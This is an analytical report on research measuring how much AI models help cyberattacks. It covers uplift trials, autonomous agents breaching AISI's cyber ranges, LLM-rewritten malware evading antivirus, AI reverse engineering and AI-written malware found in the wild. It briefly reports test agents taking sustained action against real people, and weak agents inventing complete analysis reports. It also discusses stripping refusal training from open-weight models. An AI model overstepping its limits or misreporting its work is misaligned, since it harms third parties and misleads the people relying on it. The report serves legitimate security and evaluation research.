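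Hack The Box's 2026 contest for company security teams shows how strong selection effects can be. According to the company's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, only 54 teams registered accounts for AI agents, but they included 17 of the top 25 teams. The company says this does not prove that the agents caused the better results. The agent accounts earned just 4.6% of all points awarded, and half of them were never active. Pogorelec (2026) concludes in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that the people who brought agents were those who least needed help.

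Comparing a whole contest from one year to the next avoids the bias that arises when participants choose whether to use AI, but it introduces other problems. *Skill or Shortcut* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examined six years of picoCTF, a Carnegie Mellon University competition for students and other learners. The overall solve rate for hard challenges rose from 5–7% in earlier years to more than 18% in 2026. Nearly half of active first-time competitors solved at least one hard challenge in 2026, compared with 20–26% in most earlier years. The top 50 teams solved every challenge and tied.

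The researchers could not see who used AI, and the challenges change every year. They think AI is the most plausible main cause of the sudden tripling in the solve rate, and it is hard to think of another. Some competitors' accounts also showed automated activity too fast for a person. The data can't show whether AI solved the challenges for the newcomers or had taught them enough beforehand to do it themselves. That difference matters a great deal to a school, but it hardly matters to Veldhoek whether the intruder learned anything.

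### Whether beginners or experts gain more

RAND's point estimates show larger gains for beginners, and other experiments support this pattern. In *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), 24 novices and 24 experts each reverse engineered two programs, one with a language model's help and one without, with the order and combination randomised. With the model, the novices' comprehension rate rose by about 98%, to the experts' level. The experts gained little, and the model's false statements sometimes misled them, especially about where a program was vulnerable.

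*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, studied low-skill attackers using 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at eight tasks. Those with AI-written code got 0.88 of a step further on average than those with only the internet (confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). The advantage was no longer statistically significant when the researchers analysed the results task by task. Weaker performers gained most and closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of that gain may be chance, since people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next with or without help.

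The NeuroGrid figures seem to fit the same pattern, with the AI advantage in solve rate falling from 3.2 times across all teams to 1.69 times among the top 5%. Part of this fall occurs because solve rates can't exceed 100%. If the top human teams solve 60% of the challenges, AI-assisted teams can reach at most 1.67 times that rate, whereas a human solve rate of 5% leaves room for a much larger advantage.

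In NeuroGrid, AI assistance sped up experts the most. Across all teams that solved a challenge, the median solve was 1.4 times as fast with AI, but in the top 5% it was 4.1 times as fast. The second figure may rest on very few teams, since 5% of 120 is six. RAND found a larger speed-up among novices, but its participants were all below expert level and the difference could easily be due to chance.

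The university competition suggests why expertise might help. Tang and colleagues found that people who knew the subject could tell the assistant what they had noticed and which explanations were worth pursuing, while people who didn't tended to follow a wrong idea for a long time or keep asking for the answer, hoping the next reply would be right. Competitors experienced in using AI succeeded in 62% of their exchanges on a task, compared with 27% for inexperienced ones. The inexperienced competitors' logs also contained 91% of the assistant's refusals.

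Experience with AI could also make up for missing security knowledge. Among competitors who knew little about security but had used AI a lot, 64% achieved intermediate or high scores. But only 22 people in the study reported little security knowledge. The researchers also measured AI experience by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI, and someone who has solved more than five is not quite a beginner at hacking.

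"Novice" means different things in these studies, which explains some of the disagreement. Basque and colleagues recruited mainly people who had already used language models for reverse engineering, including students who had taken courses in analysing malware. RAND would probably have counted many of them as technical participants. The least representative study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), follows a single novice using an agentic offensive framework and compares her with 29 people who had tried the same challenges. She had about six years' experience of running computer systems and was one of the paper's two authors. Her account fits RAND's finding that AI helps people to get started, but one motivated person's experience can't show how often that happens.

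I think both sides are right about different gains, as long as AI only advises. Beginners gain more new abilities, particularly on easy and medium tasks, while experts gain more speed on tasks they could already do. In the risk model described earlier, the first gain mostly adds attackers and the second adds attempts per attacker. The evidence for the beginners' gain is stronger because some of it comes from experiments that randomly assigned who got AI help, while the evidence for the experts' gain comes mainly from a contest in which teams chose whether to use it.

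Agents weaken the link between the user's skill and the result, so they probably change whether novices or experts gain more from AI. If Claude Code can solve all of RAND's challenges with almost no guidance, a novice and an expert using it will get much the same result on similar tasks, which means the novice gains far more. The expert would still have an advantage on harder targets, where the agent gets stuck or someone is watching.

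Testing this properly would mean repeating the RAND trial with agents, but people without AI are becoming an unrealistic control group. And if everyone with an agent finishes, the trial can't distinguish a good model from a better one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a possible replacement. METR randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and had them spend eight hours making the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

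The task was ordinary programming, so the figure is not direct evidence about hacking. But Opus 4.6 was one of the two models that solved RAND's challenges, and by November 2026 people were doing at least one kind of technical work almost twice as fast with its successor.

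## Tests of AI systems attacking on their own

RAND's retest needed no volunteers because AI agents did the hacking. Evaluators can give an agent a target and a goal, then record how far it gets without help. They can repeat this many times for each new model, so such tests keep up with AI progress much better than trials with people do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which commissioned RAND's first trial, has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023.

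### From single challenges to whole networks

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges and similar self-contained tasks. AISI's suite of 96 covers skills such as reverse engineering and finding and exploiting flaws. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the easiest of its four levels requires only a general technical background, while the hardest typically requires more than ten years of security experience. No model could complete any of the hardest tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

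Each challenge tests one skill, but an intruder at Veldhoek Pumps has to link dozens of steps. Irregular, a company that tests what models can do in cyberattacks, explains in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to sequence them or recover from their own mistakes. Part of the problem is that even a small chance of failure at each step adds up over a long chain. An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time, with no second tries, would complete a chain of 32 steps only 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would succeed 72% of the time. In a long attack, a small gain in reliability per step can therefore look like a sudden jump in ability.

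Cyber ranges test whether an agent can carry out a whole chain of attack steps. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Because few agents reach the end, evaluators also measure how far each one gets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

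Results on a range also depend on how long the evaluators let the agent keep trying, measured in tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that each tenfold increase in tokens improved performance by roughly the same amount. The gains had not levelled off at the largest token budgets tested, so an attacker who used more tokens than the evaluators might get further with the same model.

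### Time horizons

A time horizon expresses a model's skill as the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. Evaluators time experts on some tasks and estimate the times for others. They run the model on all the tasks and work out the task length at which it succeeds at a chosen rate. If a model succeeds at 80% of 16-minute tasks and 50% of one-hour tasks, its time horizon is 16 minutes at 80% reliability and one hour at 50%. The model itself may take more or less time than the expert.

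The 16 minutes in this example is a real estimate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives it as the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is 16 × 2^(*t*/*d*) minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. Starting from 16 minutes, the two rates give very different results:

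| Time elapsed | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 27 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 12 months | 45 minutes | 1 hour 34 minutes |
| 24 months | 2 hours 8 minutes | 9 hours 11 minutes |

Leaving out any single model moves the faster estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The firm Lyptus Research, working with ten security professionals, found a similar doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI also calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's tests on ordinary software tasks. The horizons themselves are harder to compare, because Lyptus's figure of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex is at 50% reliability, which always gives a longer horizon than 80%.

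In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did far better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI could not tell how much better, because its tasks were too short. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and also solved the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI could no longer calculate a horizon.

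The doublings may also not all represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Tasks that take people two to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones. If hacking tasks are similar, some of the early doublings in AISI's trend required little improvement. This can't explain the results from April, though, because those models succeeded on tasks that take experts many hours.

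### From a weakly defended network to a hardened one

Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts in April and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, where it got stuck in the office systems before reaching the industrial ones.

By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could easily be chance, but the newer version's success on Cooling Tower suggests a real improvement.

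Neither range had defenders or defensive software, and the agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had also planted the weaknesses that made the attacks possible. It therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access.

AISI then spent five months working with the security company SpecterOps to build a much harder range, Zero Energy. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security agency, reviewed the design. Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks, many recommended protections and no planted way in. The agents started without login details and had to gain administrative control of the research network.

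AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

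GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, less than five hours' pay at the average US wage. Its fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models did original security research, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. A setup error also let the agents reach protected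 internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the network's edge.

The setup error weakens the result, but probably not by much. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, so the extra access alone did not make the range easy. The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. A model with a true success rate of 75% would do that only about 3% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra is clearly reliable on this network. But all 23 successes were against the same network, and more runs there could not show how the models would do against another company or correct for a fault in the range itself.

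Scores are lower in tests on other targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis on an Italian website. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder. The higher score may be more relevant to a company that rarely installs updates, such as Veldhoek, because its attackers can use old flaws.

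### Safeguards and open-weight models

Ordinary users get GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI says that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Completing an attack takes many requests, so the 8.5% that get through is not the chance of completing one. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky. But an attacker who needs help with only one or two steps may need only a few requests to succeed.

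Attackers can avoid this monitoring by running an open-weight model on their own computers. They can also undo much of the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and its maker can't withdraw copies that have already been downloaded. How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

In July 2026, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The strongest open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on single tasks, but got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on The Last Ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 and well behind the strongest US models.

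Open-weight models are also cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts would help little if the model kept getting stuck at the same point, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. But an attacker could use it to target many weakly protected companies at very low cost.

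Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, argues that it is too late to keep these capabilities from attackers because open-weight models are already so useful to them. This is convincing for easy targets, but for harder ones, a few months' delay still gives defenders time to find and fix their own weaknesses with the best closed models. AISI warns that the gap it measured doesn't show whether open-weight models will soon match the jump that closed models made in April.

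### From a test score to a real attack

AISI's results do not show whether an agent could stay hidden, keep its access or cause harm in a live network. Suppose an agent breaks into Veldhoek at 6 p.m. on a Friday and takes 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. It would finish at about 9:30 on Saturday morning, before anyone there had looked at the alarms. At the water utility, however, a security team might notice the first failed attempt and disconnect the machine within minutes. RAND's Sperisen and colleagues therefore argue that tests should include active defenders.

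Evaluators also choose the target and tell the agent what to achieve, whereas a criminal has to work out which companies are worth attacking and, as Herley pointed out, may not make any money from a break-in. But a criminal can avoid hard targets. If each attempt costs $168 and only one company in 50 is weak enough, a successful break-in costs $8,400 on average. A gang expecting a ransom of $100,000 could easily afford that.

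Real networks differ from Zero Energy in ways that could help either side. Most companies use cloud services and have careless users and forgotten old systems, none of which the range included. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Some real systems are therefore easier to enter than Zero Energy.

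AISI also had an incident in which agents took sustained action against real people during a test. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls. On October 1, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work.

Test results can also understate what attackers could do. AISI calls its Zero Energy findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better software around the model, a larger budget or a skilled human could all improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

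The NCSC responded on the day AISI published its results, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes its main conclusions. The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that don't meet its basic security standards, though defenders could probably detect such attacks. It does not think the results prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

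This is an expert judgement, since nobody has measured what share of real networks the models could compromise. It seems reasonable, because a network without basic protections should be easier to enter than Zero Energy. Being able to detect an attack is also less reassuring for a company like Veldhoek, which has nobody on duty at night.

The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027. AISI's gap of four to seven months points to the same year, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026 and an equally capable open-weight model would then appear between March and June. Attackers already use cheap open-weight models. In November, the NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks that used them and exploited only known weaknesses, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC now advises organisations to disconnect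 whatever doesn't need to be on the internet and to install security updates on the rest within hours. Following this advice, Veldhoek would start with the forgotten login server.

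## Laboratory tests of AI-rewritten malware and of automated malware analysis

The agents in AISI's ranges attacked networks that nobody was monitoring. Defenders who do monitor their networks rely largely on traces from earlier attacks, and they get many of these traces by analyzing malware. Researchers have tested in the laboratory whether language models can rewrite malware so that it no longer matches the old traces, and whether they can help defenders by analyzing malware themselves.

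### From a sample to a shared indicator

When Veldhoek's security firm finds the strange program on the bookkeeper's laptop, an analyst first copies the file and looks up its hash. If another defender has already reported the same file, most of the work is done. But if the attackers have rewritten the program for Veldhoek, the lookup finds nothing and the file goes into a queue of unknown files. Large analysis platforms process about 1.2 million previously unseen files a day, according to *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (Kim, Cui and colleagues, 2026).

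Next, the analyst unpacks the program, which means removing any compression or encryption applied to its code. Tools can do this for familiar kinds of packing, but an unfamiliar kind may take hours by hand. If every variant is packed differently, the analyst may have to start again each time.

An analyst then reads the program's code. *BinMetric* (2025) gives the example of a company's security team that maps which parts of a program call which others, converts the machine code back into something like a programming language, and works through the complicated algorithms. This is static analysis, which examines a program without running it. The analyst can also run the program in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what the program does. But sandboxes are expensive to use on millions of files, and some malware detects them or waits a long time before doing anything. A rewritten variant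 takes longer to read because its code looks unfamiliar, even to an analyst who recently read a similar version.

While reading, the analyst collects traces such as the address of the attackers' server or the name of a file that the malware creates. The analyst then writes a detection rule, a description that security software can compare with files or activity. If the rule is too narrow, it misses the next variant, and if it is too broad, it blocks legitimate software. Finally, the firm shares what it has found. How long each indicator stays useful to other defenders depends on whether it survives rewriting:

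| Indicator | Effect of rewriting the code |
|---|---|
| File fingerprint | Changes every time |
| Exact code pattern | Disappears if the attacker rewrites that stretch of code |
| Server address | Stays the same until the attacker moves to another server |
| Behaviour | Stays largely the same, because the malware still has to do its job |
| Attacker's goal | Stays the same |

Suppose Veldhoek's attackers produce 30 variants in 30 days and the analyst spends four hours on each. That takes 120 hours, most of a working month, and produces 30 fingerprints that each match one file. One rule that recognises a program overwriting thousands of documents might cover all 30 variants. If the analyst spends four hours understanding the first variant, then 16 hours writing the rule and testing it against backup software and other legitimate programs, the total is 20 hours.

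The figure of 120 hours also depends on the analyst treating every file as new. If the analyst can see that the later files are related to the first, and needs only 15 minutes to confirm each one, all 30 take just over 11 hours. The amount of work rewriting creates for defenders therefore depends on whether it hides the relationship between variants and whether it gets them past the scanner.

### Rewriting existing malware

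*LLMalMorph* (2025) reports a test with ten Windows malware programs with public source code. Codestral, an open-weight model running on a single graphics card, rewrote them in six ways, producing 618 variants. The researchers submitted these to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines, and to Hybrid Analysis, a similar service.

On VirusTotal, 449 of the variants (73%) had a lower detection rate than the original program. For the simplest program, which had only 230 lines of code, the share of engines that flagged it fell from 72% to 41% on average. The share fell by 10 to 16 percentage points for four others, and by less than two points for the longest, which was part of the Conti ransomware.

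A lower detection rate is no use to an attacker if the malware stops working. The researchers compared the requests that each variant made to Windows with those of the original, and counted a variant as working if the two sequences matched closely. Among the variants with lower detection, the share that still worked ranged from 20% for Conti to 86% for another ransomware program, with an average of 52% across the ten programs. The figure of at least 66% in the study's summary applies only to the four programs with the highest shares. If the average of 52% held for all 449 variants with lower detection, about 230 of the 618 variants were both harder to detect and still working.

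Many variants also needed human repair before they would compile into a program that could run. One of the researchers, an expert in this kind of malware, spent 13.67 hours on the repairs, or 1.3 minutes per variant and about 3.5 minutes for each of the roughly 230 useful ones. At that rate, an equally skilled attacker could repair enough code for 30 useful variants in under two hours. A novice probably couldn't, because the repairs required knowledge of programming and Windows.

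The researchers also tried Malguise, an older tool that alters finished malware without a language model, on four of the programs. On VirusTotal, the AI-written variants had average detection rates two to six percentage points lower than Malguise's for three of these programs, and slightly higher for the fourth. The comparison is rough because Malguise made only one variant of each program and was designed to fool a different type of detector. Still, the similar results suggest that a small language model's main effect in 2025 was to give more people access to disguises that specialists could already produce.

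The study's most striking figure, a 91% success rate against a machine-learning detector, is the best result from 24 combinations of program and rewriting method. In 15 of the 24, no variant got past the detector. The researchers also tried two other machine-learning detectors, but these had failed to recognise even the original programs, so those tests could not measure whether rewriting helped the malware evade detection.

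*SecRL-Prune* (2026) reports a larger drop in detection from a smaller change. Of 63 antivirus engines on VirusTotal, 28 flagged the original version of one malicious program. After two compressed language models each rewrote a single function in it, 12 engines flagged one model's version and nine flagged the other's. The test covered only three malware samples, so it shows that such large drops can happen but not how common they are.

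### Writing the same malware 200 times

In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write a data-stealing program from scratch 200 times. They tested every version in isolation to make sure it worked. For half of the versions, they only described what the program should do, and each cost $0.41 on average. For the other half, they also told the model to make each version different from the earlier ones, which raised the average cost to $0.73.

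At the higher price, 30 variants cost about $22. The analyst's 120 hours would cost almost 190 times as much, over $4,100, at the average US wage used in the phishing estimates. Security analysts usually earn more than that average.

The versions really were different. Hortea and colleagues compared the program's four parts separately, using software that groups similar code. For three of the parts, the software could not place 88% to 93% of the deliberately varied versions in any group. This makes it harder for the analyst to recognise each variant in 15 minutes, at least if the firm relies on that kind of software to find related files.

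However, a single code pattern matched all the versions, because the model had left some of the shared code unchanged. Hortea and colleagues call this diversity "wide but shallow" and conclude that traditional detection rules still work against such malware.

This conclusion is probably too optimistic. The researchers already had all the versions when they looked for the pattern. An analyst who has only the first one can't tell which stretches of code will reappear, though comparing two or three variants would help a lot. Some of the similarity also came from the experiment's requirements for how the parts of the program had to fit together. Although the researchers excluded patterns consisting only of standard programming terms, they don't report testing the rule on legitimate software, so its rate of false alarms is unknown.

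Very small models did much worse. Hortea and colleagues ran seven on their own computers, and the best, with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the model), wrote working code for one part of the program in 5.1% of attempts. But attackers may not need a model from a leading AI company. In the 2025 study, Codestral, which has 22 billion parameters and is still small by current standards, produced many working variants with a little human help.

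### From a detection rate to a protected computer

A VirusTotal result is the share of antivirus engines that flag a file, not the chance that the file will infect a computer. Veldhoek uses one antivirus product rather than 63, so a drop from 28 to 12 in the number of engines that detect a program leaves it worse off only if its own product is among those that stopped detecting the program.

The products that change their verdict may also tend to be the weaker ones. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found that most of the ten leading antivirus products it examined resisted altered malware fairly well, while some others on VirusTotal were easy to fool. The researchers altered the malware with specialised tools, so the pattern may differ for code rewritten by a language model. But the finding shows how the average detection rate could drop sharply while most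 customers' protection stayed almost unchanged.

The engines in the 2025 study mainly examined files without running them. An antivirus product on a real computer may also watch what programs do, which rewriting the code changes much less. Hortea and colleagues deliberately left behavioural detection out of their tests. Nobody checked whether a good behavioural rule would have caught all 200 of their versions, but it might well have, since every version had to find files, encrypt them and send them to a server.

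Laboratory detection rates can also overstate how well defenders do. The ten programs in the 2025 study were already public, so antivirus companies had had time to learn to detect them. A criminal's private malware might have a much lower detection rate even before rewriting, so rewriting could reduce it less. A better test would run variants on computers with up-to-date protection and count how many did damage before anything stopped them.

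### Language models as reverse engineers

In the trial by Basque and colleagues, a model's help brought novices up to the experts' level in reverse engineering. Experts using the model got through some standard algorithms about 2.4 times as fast, but they spent longer on some of the code unique to the program. The model's false statements misled some participants, but misunderstandings were equally common overall with and without its help, appearing in 10 of 48 reports in each case.

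Participants in that trial used models such as GPT-4o, which could only assist. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave the same two programs to nine newer models working as agents and scored their reports out of seven for understanding. These are some of the average scores:

| | Network server | File manager |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
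| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Ten worst people | 1.7 | 0.7 |

The three strongest agents took about 11 minutes per program on average, compared with 75 and 47 minutes for the best people. One of the three, Kimi K3, is an open-weight model, so a security firm could use it without sending a client's files to an AI company, although it needs expensive hardware. A much smaller open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, also matched the best people on the network server when the researchers gave it all the code at once.

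The two programs were small, with 26 functions each, and neither was malicious or obfuscated in the usual ways. Their code was public before some of the models finished training, so those models may have seen it. The strong agents typically read most of the program once and seldom reread anything, whereas people returned to the same functions repeatedly. The agents' approach works only if the code fits into the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. Doria and colleagues checked 4,000 real programs and found that a window of a million tokens was too small for 1.9% of Linux system programs and 39.1% of Windows applications.

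A weak agent could be worse than none, because someone without the skill to check its report might act on false findings. In 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the agent hardly examined the program but still produced a complete report, which it had made up.

### Obfuscated code and false indicators

Obfuscated code is a harder test, and the earliest evidence on it is discouraging. In *Digital Camouflage*, Böke and Torka (2025) asked GPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to tell code with security flaws from safe code, using 40 short samples before and after a conventional tool had obfuscated them. The models were much less accurate on the obfuscated versions. None of the samples was malware, although the study presents the result as a problem for malware detection. With so few samples and such old models, the study is weak evidence about what AI can do with disguised malware now.

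Kim and colleagues provide better evidence. They had a range of language models extract indicators (web addresses, network addresses and file traces) from 634 real malicious scripts without running them. Two security experts had already identified the indicators in each script.

The leading models found up to 91.7% of the indicators in plain sight, but only 31–46% of those that required following the script's logic. They also did worse on longer scripts. The best overall score was 65.4, where 100 means finding every indicator and reporting no false ones. For example, a model would score 65 if it found 65 of 100 real indicators and added 35 false ones. If one of the false ones was the address of Veldhoek's bank, automatically blocking the whole list would cut the company off from its bank.

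When smaller models got stuck, they often copied the example indicators from their instructions. Kim and colleagues gave one of these models extra tools and training, which raised the share of correct indicators in its reports from 31% to 48%. *LCC-LLM* (2026) also lists unsupported indicators and invented claims about threats among the typical errors of AI malware analysis.

Results on other defensive tasks vary widely between models. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 80.5% on malware analysis tasks of medium to high difficulty, while some of the other ten models scored below 50%. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) tested models on recorded network traffic from 17 malware incidents. A version of Meta's Llama running on the researchers' own hardware found 81% of what it was supposed to find, compared with 64–69% for most of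 the OpenAI models, though these figures don't count false findings.

Attackers can also disguise their code to try to confuse the AI that reads it. *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026) deals with such attacks on language models that help with reverse engineering. These attacks matter more as companies rely on such systems for real work. In August 2025, Microsoft announced Project Ire, a system that identifies malware autonomously, and Doria and colleagues mention another agent, BINREX, that industry already uses on malware.

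If the strongest agents had the same speed advantage over people on malware as on Doria and colleagues' two programs, they could analyze the 30 variants in 17 to 29 hours. An analyst who then spent half an hour checking each result would need 15 hours instead of 120. Half an hour might be enough for a variant whose server address is not hidden, but probably not for a heavily disguised one, because the analyst would also have to look for indicators that the agent had missed. In Kim and colleagues' test, even the leading models missed more than half of the best-hidden indicators.

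## What recovered attack code shows

Hortea and colleagues knew that a model had written their 200 data-stealing programs because they had asked it to. The analyst at Veldhoek's security firm has only the strange file from the bookkeeper's laptop and must work out whether a model wrote any of it. Files from real operations are still valuable evidence because they show what attackers chose to use, including the parts that didn't work.

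### Signs that a model wrote the code

Investigators rely mostly on style to judge whether a model wrote the code. Models learn from tutorials and other well-explained code, so they tend to add comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores, to everything they write, whereas someone writing malware has little reason to explain it to strangers. Other signs are textbook formatting, long descriptive names and details that the model invented.

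Sometimes the code also contains traces of a particular AI tool. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes COINBAIT, a phishing kit that imitated a cryptocurrency exchange. The kit recorded each step of a theft in wordy messages like those developers use for testing, and it loaded images from Lovable, a service that builds apps with AI. The link to Lovable is better evidence than the messages, which a person could have written.

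Microsoft (2025) had only the code's style as evidence when it examined whether AI had written a phishing attachment from August 2025. Its analysts suspected AI and asked Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI tool, to assess the code. Security Copilot listed five signs: long, redundant names; an over-engineered structure; generic comments in formal business language; formulaic disguises; and technically correct extras that the attack didn't need. It rated the code very likely to be AI-written. Microsoft gives no error rate for such judgements, and a model may be biased toward confirming the suspicion behind the question. Microsoft says only that the attackers "likely" used AI.

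An invented example shows how style can mislead in both directions. Suppose a model wrote 200 of 1,000 malicious files, and that the telltale style appears in 60% of AI-written files and 5% of human-written ones. An analyst who relies on style will flag 160 files, of which 120 are AI-written and 40 are human-written, and will miss the other 80 AI-written files. If a model wrote 500 of the 1,000 files, 92% of the flagged files would be AI-written instead of 75%. The same style is therefore better evidence of AI use now than in 2023, because more programmers use AI.

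Missed cases may be the bigger problem. Converting code into a finished program normally removes the comments, so the method works best on scripts, which computers run directly from their text. A skilled developer may also leave nothing unusual in the code.

VoidLink is Linux malware with more than 30 add-on modules. Check Point Research's analysts at first thought a coordinated team had built it, according to the company's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026). Then they found internal files that the developer had left on an openly accessible server. The files set out a 30-week project for three teams, with schedules and coding rules, but Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) concludes that a model wrote the plan and that one person probably used an AI agent to carry it out. Within a week, the malware was working and had grown to more than 88,000 lines.

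This evidence is much stronger than evidence from coding style. The files were dated, the code closely followed the written rules, and Check Point had watched the malware grow far faster than the plan allowed. When its researchers gave the same plans to the same AI tool, the tool began producing similar code. The security company Elastic, which separately obtained some of VoidLink's source code, calls Check Point's evidence "compelling" in *Illuminating VoidLink*.

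Check Point now advises analysts to assume that AI may have helped write any malware they find. It also asks how many other advanced programs came from AI without leaving such files behind, which nobody can determine from the code alone. Careless attackers leave in comments that reveal the use of AI, so the malware that analysts can identify as AI-written is probably lower in quality than AI-written malware in general.

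IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes Slopoly as "likely AI-generated" malware that a criminal group, Hive0163, used in a real ransomware attack in early 2026. Its structure and extensive comments pointed to AI generation, according to Security Affairs' *AI-assisted Slopoly malware powers Hive0163’s ransomware campaigns*. IBM's analysts called the code "mediocre" and "unspectacular", but one of them said this was "likely temporary", as IT Brew (2026) reports. The code still gave the group access to a server for more than a week.

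### Filler code

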